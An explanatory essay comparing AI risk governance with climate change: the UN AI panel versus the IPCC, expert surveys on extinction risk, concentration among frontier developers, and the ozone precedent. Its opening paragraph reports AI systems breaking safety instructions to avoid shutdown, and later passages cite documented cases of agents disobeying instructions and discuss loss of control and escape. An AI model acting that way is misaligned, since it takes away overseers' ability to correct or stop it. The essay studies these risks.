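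Their worry about dilution was more about breadth than censorship, and the preliminary report partly supports it. The report covers seven areas, from economics to child safety. It describes AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and also machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turning "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Both problems deserve attention, and the second matters far more today to a clinic in Asmara. But the report contains little about how likely an AI takeover is. Leaving out the broader topics has a drawback too, since many governments care more about missing the benefits of AI than about its extreme risks, and might ignore a report on those risks alone.

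Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, to keep some government ownership without giving any single state a veto. Any member could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The final report would need the same majority, so 14 states acting together could still block it, whereas in the IPCC one can be enough. The UN chose 40 individual experts instead.

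It is hard to say whether that was a mistake. The argument for approval assumes that agreement binds governments later, and the American record with the IPCC counts against it. The United States attended every IPCC plenary from the panel's founding in 1988 until 2025, and its delegates helped approve decades of summaries, but a later administration still rejected the panel altogether.

### Summarizing a thin literature

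An IPCC author can draw on long series of measurements and thousands of peer-reviewed papers. Much important AI research appears without peer review because researchers want to publish quickly. The UN's AI panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions in several areas, including how AI affects jobs and growth and how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. On jobs, it reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on employment in Denmark.

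But the IPCC also started before its science was mature. Its first report, in 1990, said that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention anyway. An assessment can be useful while the evidence is weak if it states clearly how weak the evidence is, as the IPCC does with its confidence ratings. Morse and colleagues recommend that an AI report include every credible position where experts differ. An assessment can also direct research money to gaps in the evidence, and Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel they proposed to help develop measurements where none existed.

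The comparison with 1990 is limited because the IPCC already had the physics of warming to guide its first report. A report that accurately sets out five positions on loss of control may not help a minister decide which to act on. The UN panel addresses this problem by stating that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that there are documented cases in which they did not. This is careful and probably right, but it doesn't give governments a probability to plan with.

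Pouget and colleagues think independent scientists are better placed than governments to go further and write scenarios and forecasts. Governments could easily fight over such passages because the evidence could not settle the argument. A panel on a young and uncertain subject may therefore need more distance from governments than the IPCC has, at least until the science improves.

### The position of the United States

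The United States let the resolution that created the UN panel pass without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, its delegate asked for a recorded vote on the 40 members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

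By then President Trump had also ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. His memorandum of 7 January 2026, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists it among 66 bodies for the country to leave. The administration's reason, quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), was that many of these bodies "promote radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

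Whether the United States has "left" the IPCC depends partly on what "left" means. According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC has no exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government leaves by no longer taking part, and the United States had already stopped. It missed both plenaries in 2025, nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing that year. American scientists found other ways to take part, with help from universities and philanthropies, and 55 of the assessment's authors work at American institutions. A future president could send a delegation to the next meeting.

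The IPCC can survive losing the support of the United States, which has provided about 30% of all the voluntary contributions in its history. Other countries covered the gap when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, and scientists in any country can measure the atmosphere. An AI panel, however, needs test results from American companies. Most frontier developers are American, and American sites hold about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN panel, but they serve as individuals and cannot oblige anyone to hand over test results. The US government is best placed to require this of the companies, but it voted against the panel.

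## Does the claim that experts agree carry over from climate to AI?

Consensus messaging tries to change people's beliefs by telling them how many experts agree on a claim. Climate campaigners have done this for more than a decade, usually by saying that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. Some people who warn about AI now make a similar appeal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Whether the method carries over depends on how well it worked for climate and whether AI experts agree on anything comparable.

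### Where the 97% comes from

In the best-known count, published in 2013, John Cook and colleagues collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned global warming or global climate change. Volunteers rated whether each abstract endorsed human-caused warming, rejected it or took no position. About two thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Critics complained that this threw away most of the sample, but a paper on coral bleaching, for example, has little reason to restate what causes warming. Counts of the peer-reviewed literature now range from 97% to 99.9%, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024).

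The consensus figure covers only the cause of warming, not how dangerous it is or what governments should do. Agreement is lower on those questions, even among climate scientists. In a survey of IPCC authors, 88% said climate change was a crisis.

### What the message does to an audience

Consensus messaging is based on the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015. Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. According to the model, hearing the true figure raises their estimate, which is the "gateway" belief. The higher estimate makes them surer that warming is real, human-caused and worrying, and those beliefs make them more willing to support action.

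Van der Linden's team tested the model on about 1,100 Americans and reported that it fitted the data. Dan Kahan of Yale reanalysed the same data in 2017 and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their climate beliefs or support for action. The team replied that the model predicts an indirect effect through the earlier steps, which can exist even when the final difference between the groups is too small to detect. That is statistically possible, but a campaigner who wants a law passed cares mainly about the final difference.

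The 27-country test measured that difference on a larger scale. Its researchers recruited 10,527 people online and divided them into three groups. One group read a control message, another read the 97% message, and a third read the 97% message plus the finding that 88% of IPCC authors see a crisis. The researchers reported effects as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, d can be converted to the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would score above, where 50% means no effect.

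| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect (d) | Share of the control group that the average reader would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause warming | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that warming is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly changed people's estimates of how much scientists agree. It changed their views of the climate only slightly, and the data gave weak evidence against any effect on support for action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found a similar pattern, with a sizeable effect on the estimate of agreement and small effects on belief and worry. One of them also examined support for policy, across consensus messages and several other kinds of message, and found no effect.

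The 27-country samples may understate the message's effect. Two thirds of the participants had a university degree, and their average estimate of scientific agreement was already 85% before they read anything. People who started with lower estimates shifted more, including those on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. The message is short and cheap to distribute, so even a small effect could matter if it reached millions of people. But the experiment did not measure beliefs before and after the message in the way needed to test the gateway chain.

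The third group's result is the most relevant to AI. Adding the 88% figure did not further increase belief, worry or support for action. The researchers suggest that 88% may be too low, since other studies found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists weakens the message. AI researchers disagree much more than that about the likelihood of catastrophe.

### What AI experts expect

In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They worded the question about extinction differently for different groups. In one version, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views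 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

The gap between those two numbers shows how far apart the researchers were. The median was 5%, so half of them gave 5% or less. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%.

Many individual researchers were also unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

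Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Their own results support this. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. That a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years is a strong reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement.

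O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a different survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

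O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. Their question cannot quite show that, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name fake news, which is already here, as their greatest worry. The two surveys are compatible, but each side of the argument can cite a statistic from one of them.

Newer studies of expert opinion have not produced a common number either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will improve. The forecasters also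 disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one grew that large. The median expert thought smaller harms were much more likely, giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks more like a consensus. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and members can normally revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025 its 272 experts judged that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But "catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Online crime reported to the FBI cost nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would pass the financial threshold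 without any deaths. Someone who hears only that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe will probably think of mass deaths.

### Two sentences about experts

A campaigner could say "97% agree that humans cause warming" or "Half of researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% or more." The second is a fair summary of a median estimate of 5%.

In the climate sentence, 97% is the share of experts who endorse the same claim about the cause of something already happening, and physical measurements support that claim. In the AI sentence, "half" is also a share of people, but "5%" is the lowest chance that anyone in that half gave to an event that has never happened, so the people in that half need not agree with one another.

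The AI sentence is so imprecise that it would be equally true of two surveys with very different results. In one hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 50 say 1% and 50 say 5%, for an average of 3%. In another of the same size, 50 say 1% and 50 say 60%, for an average of about 30%.

An audience used to the climate message could easily misread the 5% figure. Some people may hear that half of researchers expect extinction, or that researchers jointly calculated a 5% risk. Others may assume that the remaining half see no danger, although that half would include a researcher who said 2%, which is still an appalling risk. And people who have learned from climate campaigns to expect 97% agreement from real science may decide that an evenly divided field has not found anything yet.

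Advocates make this kind of slip themselves. To support its claim of a "broad consensus", the treaty proposal cites the finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which means that 62% gave it less than 10%. The figure is also conditional on the existence of AI that can outperform people at every task, which readers can easily miss.

There is still a good argument for using the AI sentence, because a warning does not need a consensus. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge put the chance of collapse at 5% or more, the council would close it without waiting for the other half to agree. The important point is that many qualified people cannot rule out extinction, and a listener who takes only that from the sentence has understood it. However, the engineers would have load calculations and records of past bridge failures to support their estimates,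 and AI researchers have no evidence as solid for extinction.

Estimates like these can alarm people even when nobody claims that experts agree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, triggered the panic and drew over 110 million views. Axios summed up the public's question as why anyone was racing towards "a technology its own builders believe could destroy us", a hedged description that fits a researcher who puts the odds at 1% as well as one who puts them at 60%.

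### The statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety used no numbers in its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

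The organizers introduced their short statement by saying that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. They wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Consensus messaging works in a similar way, but this statement was aimed at experts as much as at the public. A researcher who worried privately could now see that Hinton and Bengio were worried too.

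The sentence, which is the most famous attempt to signal agreement about AI risk, does not mention climate change, and the introduction gives no reason for leaving it out. One possible reason is that pandemics and nuclear war fit the word "extinction" more readily, since both can kill enormous numbers of people quickly.

The sentence is about priority, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign it. That helped the organizers gather a wide range of names, but it also limits what can be concluded from them. A petition also records only the people who agree, so it can't show what share of experts agree. Cook's team, by contrast, counted the papers that rejected human-caused warming as well as those that endorsed it. Climate sceptics' Oregon Petition has over 31,000 American signers who say they have science degrees, but that total shows almost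 nothing about what climate scientists think.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a later statement, has the same limit but contains a more definite request. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement mentions a "real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but gives no odds of extinction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies and countries may need ways to coordinate.

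### The Harvard audience

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked people about the 2023 sentence at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

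Agreement with the sentence rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. The mean estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

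These people had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and nearly all of them agreed with the sentence before the talk began. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with it, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and one of its two researchers was the speaker. Some people may also have felt they should give higher answers straight after the talk. The study is weak evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views. It did not test consensus messaging, because the event was about the arguments and not about how many experts accept them.

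People who endorse the 2023 sentence can still disagree widely about the size of the risk. Before the talk, 93% of the audience endorsed it, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. So more than a third of the audience thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority while thinking extinction would probably not happen.

If anyone has run the AI equivalent of the 27-country test, it is not well known. Such a test should try several true statements about experts, since "half give at least 5%" and "only 3% worry about it most" could shift people's views in opposite directions. The climate results suggest that any of these statements would have only a modest effect.

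### What AI experts do agree on

AI experts come closer to agreement on what to do now. Grace and colleagues found broad support for giving more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many hardly knew the literature they were judging, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

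Support for stronger measures is weaker. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a striking result for a field asked about its own work, but the majority is too small to call a consensus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that American and Chinese experts, if asked what the risks are and how to address them, would give contradictory answers with "no clear majority". It also predicts that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

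The AI claim most comparable to "humans cause warming" is probably one about present systems. The UN panel's finding that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions is one example, because researchers can check it against documented failures. A campaigner could say that experts agree on this without misleading anyone. However, the finding is less frightening than a probability of extinction, and the audience has to work out why it matters.

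The climate debate also offers a lesson that doesn't depend on how many experts agree. In his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that it is disheartening to read a climate denier repeating an argument whose standard rebuttal takes two seconds to find. He admits that until recently his own reasons for dismissing AI extinction were of the same kind. He says he is far too uncertain about the risk to urge any particular view on his readers, and asks only that people who dismiss it learn the replies to their first objections.

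## Does the comparison hide how few organizations build the most powerful AI?

Countries have a financial incentive to free-ride on climate policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. The world gains a net $150, but a country that suffers 1% of the damage gets back only $2 of its $50. It does better to leave the cutting to others, and every other country can reason the same way. Nearly 200 governments face this choice, along with billions of people who drive cars and heat homes.

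Writers on AI risk often borrow this account. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of companies and individuals who put profit and convenience ahead of preventing the harm from their emissions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that people don't want a climate catastrophe but often lack a strong enough incentive to cut their emissions much. Both apply the same reasoning to an AI arms race, in which rivals build dangerous systems for fear of falling behind. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research on AI safety and AI ethics and found that about one paper in seven discussed competition as a collective-action problem. Those papers largely agreed that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable.

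Climate change and the AI arms race involve similar incentives but very different numbers of actors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses individuals in its climate example, while its arms race is between the American and Chinese governments and a few corporations. A reader who remembers only that both are collective-action problems could easily miss this difference.

### How many developers there are

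Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large American developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, expresses computing power as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table's last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch's rough figure for all the AI chips then running worldwide, from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

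| Developer | Computing power, in millions of H100s (90% range) | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% |

Together the five had about 38% of the total. The figure is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold by then were already running. If only 12 million were running, the share would be about half. Much of the remaining computing power does other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

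Computing power alone does not determine who counts as a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) also includes organizations with fewer chips whose models can compete globally, such as the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms. Counting all of them gives 11 frontier developers, controlled from two countries. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.)

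High costs limit how many organizations can build the most powerful AI. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025), a forum post, estimated that the computing system needed to train a frontier model cost $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025. It counted the same five companies as the only ones that had such a system and were trying to build AGI.

The developers also have few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centers. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so those two governments have jurisdiction over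 roughly four fifths of it.

### Two ways that individual efforts add up

The difficulty of a collective-action problem depends partly on whether one actor or some combination of actors determines the result, as de Neufville (2021) notes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper written with Seth Baum.

Warming depends on total emissions, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's failure to cut. An emitter responsible for 1% of emissions can therefore change the total by only 1%.

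In a weakest-link problem, the least careful actor decides the result. If each village on an island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, and the other villages gain nothing by building theirs higher. AI takeover could work in a similar way, because a single system that escaped human control might be enough to cause it, and every other developer's precautions would not bring that system back under control.

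Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that at least one causes it. If four of the developers become more careful and cut their risk to 0.5% each, but the fifth is careless and has a 10% risk, the combined chance rises to 11.8%.

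| Chance of catastrophe at each developer | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% |
| Four at 0.25%, one at 10% | 10.9% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 5% | 6.9% |
| All five at 0.5% | 2.5% |

Without the careless company, the total risk would fall from 11.8% to 2.0%, so that company accounts for more than four fifths of it. Halving the careless company's risk would lower the total by almost five percentage points, while halving the risks of all four careful companies would lower it by less than one.

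Small independent risks nearly add up. If five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% sum, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. But one of the five can account for most of the risk, and its failure alone would be enough for a catastrophe, which is not true of any single emitter.

Even with only five companies, each is tempted to free-ride. If each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and one closes down, the combined chance falls from 9.6% to 7.8%. That company has given up its whole business to reduce the danger by less than two percentage points, and its rivals take its customers.

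Real risks are unlikely to be independent. If all five companies relied on the same flawed safety method, they might all fail in the same circumstances, and the combined chance would be closer to 2% than to 9.6%. Competition could instead raise the combined chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how a company that cuts its safety testing puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, so a careless developer may make careful ones less careful.

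Nobody knows how much the real companies differ. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave seven developers in the summer of 2025. Grades for sharing information about products and risks ran from A- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek. No company scored above a D for preparing for extreme risks. The grades measure companies' preparations, not their chances of disaster, but they suggest that the example may be optimistic about its careful companies.

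A climate agreement that covered 80% of emissions would deal with most of the problem, but an AI agreement that covered four of the five developers could leave out most of the danger. The rules therefore need to raise the minimum standard more than the average. Grey and Segerie give the example of medicine, where drug companies compete fiercely but few gain by neglecting safety, because of mandatory testing and the threat of lawsuits.

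### What talk of shared responsibility leaves out

Climate campaigns have long asked people to fly less, eat less meat and turn down the heating. Someone who hears that AI is the same kind of problem may conclude that the remedy is personal restraint, such as using chatbots less. OpenAI has around a billion users, so a person who gives up ChatGPT reduces its audience by about a billionth. Only about half of the company's computing power served users in 2025, and the rest went into research and training new models. Revenue from users helps pay for that research, but only an enormous boycott could affect it.

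Someone who hears AI risk compared to climate change may conclude that everyone is responsible and never ask who can make the decisions. A few chief executives can delay a model, and the American and Chinese governments can order them to. People have more influence over those decisions as voters, employees or shareholders than as customers. Saying that everyone is responsible can also suit the companies. In the 2000s, BP encouraged people to calculate their own carbon footprints, and critics later accused it of drawing attention away from oil producers.

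The comparison could plausibly hide how few organizations build the most powerful AI, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Many people may already blame technology companies, in which case the comparison would do little harm.

### Fossil fuel producers are few too

Contrasting a handful of AI companies with billions of drivers is slightly unfair, because it compares producers with customers. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces emissions to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. It links 32 of them to over half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, and all 166 active producers in its database to 80%.

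Someone who thinks of climate change in terms of fossil fuel producers would not be misled by the comparison, and might ask who produces AI. Some lawmakers already take this approach to climate. New York has passed a law requiring large fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion toward climate damage, and Vermont has a similar law. In Germany, a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE over the threat from melting glaciers. The court dismissed the case in 2025, but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for such harm.

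Even so, fossil fuel production is spread more widely than frontier AI development. The five largest producers account for 18% of emissions, and the largest, Saudi Aramco, for 4.3%. If Aramco closed, emissions would fall by at most that much, and probably less, because other producers would pump more oil.

AI can also cause harm at a different point. Nearly 90% of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, so ending them means replacing many cars, furnaces and power stations. Harm from AI misuse also comes from what customers do with the product, but loss of control could begin inside a developer's own data center before any customer had used the model.

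The climate record also shows that even a small number of producers can be hard to restrain. State-owned companies account for over half of emissions and make up 16 of the 20 largest producers. When more than 80 countries proposed a plan to move away from fossil fuels at the UN climate conference in November 2025, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others blocked it. The governments best able to restrain the producers often had the most to lose by doing so. The United States and China may be in a similar position with AI.

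### If the technology spreads

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that AI may not stay under the control of so few organizations. Kembery calls the current situation, in which powerful models need huge data centers, "Big Compute". These data centers are expensive and hard to hide, so regulators have only a few companies to watch. In the alternative, "Proliferation", far more people can train or adapt dangerous models, and governments may not know who they are.

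Kembery describes several ways this could happen. Better methods let small models do what only large ones could before. When companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Users get new abilities out of old models with clever instructions or a little extra training. Networks could also pool many people's chips, although in 2024 one such network offered only 85 advanced chips, while a middling AI company might own thousands. Kembery also cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

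Kembery thinks climate change is a better metaphor than the atomic bomb for a world like this, because "self-interested actors acting as individuals" would make choices that gradually add up to a danger that needs global action.

The evidence since 2024 is mixed. The most advanced work still needs enormous resources, and OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But new abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best model with public weights was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking and other cyber tasks. The number of actors that matter therefore depends on the danger. Only about a dozen organizations could cause a catastrophe that required the most capable model in existence, but far more people could cause one that required only the abilities the best models had half a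 year earlier.

Proliferation would make AI resemble climate change in the number of actors, but the risks would still add up differently. One person who used a model to help make a deadly virus might kill millions, whereas no single motorist can wreck the climate. If 100 developers each had the 2% chance of causing a catastrophe from the earlier example, the combined chance would be 87%. Adding developers also makes it more likely that one of them is reckless, and the others could not make up for that by being careful.

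The spread also often starts with one company's decision. Every model with public weights comes from a developer that chose to publish it, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. Kembery therefore suggests moving fast on reversible steps and slowing down on irreversible ones. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Kembery also sees a wider responsibility, since the people and websites that share tricks for defeating safeguards affect the outcome too. But that responsibility belongs to those who publish dangerous models and methods, and has little to do with how often anyone uses a chatbot.

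### The ozone precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be a closer precedent for governing AI than any climate treaty. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer that shields the planet from ultraviolet light. Consumers all over the world used CFCs, but relatively few companies made them, and DuPont supplied about a quarter of the market. Governments could therefore regulate the factories without asking people to give up their refrigerators. Every UN member eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

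Grey and Segerie say the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists clearly agreed about the danger, substitutes for CFCs were available, and developing countries received money and technology that made joining attractive. An AI agreement could copy the financial part, for instance by giving countries without frontier developers cheap access to approved models. Scientific agreement is harder to reach because AI researchers disagree widely about the danger.

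The biggest difficulty is the lack of a substitute. A refrigerator still keeps milk cold with a new coolant, but nobody knows how to build a system with all the useful abilities of a frontier model and none of the dangerous ones. Specialized systems can replace frontier models only for some jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, and it could sell the replacement chemicals, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their models.

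Grey and Segerie also argue that AI involves "more diverse actors" than climate change. That is true if we count everyone who adapts or uses AI, but not if we count only the few companies that train the most capable models.

Even the successful replacement of CFCs had a serious side effect. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. A limit on the size of training runs could similarly push AI developers toward methods that the limit does not cover.

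Cihon and his co-authors also explain why having few producers could make an agreement harder to reach. Talks on new technologies tend to go badly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join. Weakening an AI agreement to bring in a reluctant power could defeat its purpose, but so could leaving that power out. Negotiating several narrow agreements might help, because powerful states could sign some and refuse others.

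Ozone depletion, like warming, depends on total emissions, so the Montreal Protocol could tolerate some cheating. Air sampling could also reveal it. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The illegal production did limited damage before it fell again. AI chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. A small leak of chips could also do more harm than a small leak of CFCs, which slightly delays the ozone layer's recovery, because one reckless developer in any country could use the chips to undo the precautions of all the others.

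## Does the comparison make AI harm sound slow and survivable?

Someone who hears that AI is like climate change may expect the danger to grow over decades, with time to adapt, and may also expect humanity to survive it. Either belief can be true without the other, because how fast a danger grows doesn't determine whether humanity survives it.

Some people do treat a slow risk as a survivable one. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 lines of argument from debates about AI and existential risk. One is that AI progress is narrow and gradual, so an existential catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible. Slow progress would be good evidence that a catastrophe is not imminent, but weak evidence that one can't happen.

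### How fast each danger grows

Warming depends on total emissions, so each year adds only a little. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on uncertainty in world politics, notes that ice caps would keep melting and seas rising even after net emissions reached zero, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

Climate change could speed up at tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. Ice reflects sunlight, for example, so when it melts, the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat and melts more ice. But the full damage can come long after a threshold is crossed. The West Antarctic ice sheet could pass the point of no return this century and still take many centuries to melt. The Atlantic currents that carry heat to Europe could collapse faster, but that would probably still take decades.

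AI's abilities are growing much faster than the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which rises by a little over 1% in two years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if AI can complete a one-hour task today, in two years it could complete tasks that take between 11 and 64 hours. A chart in the panel's report puts the doubling time at 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024. At the recent rate, task length would grow about 37-fold in two years.

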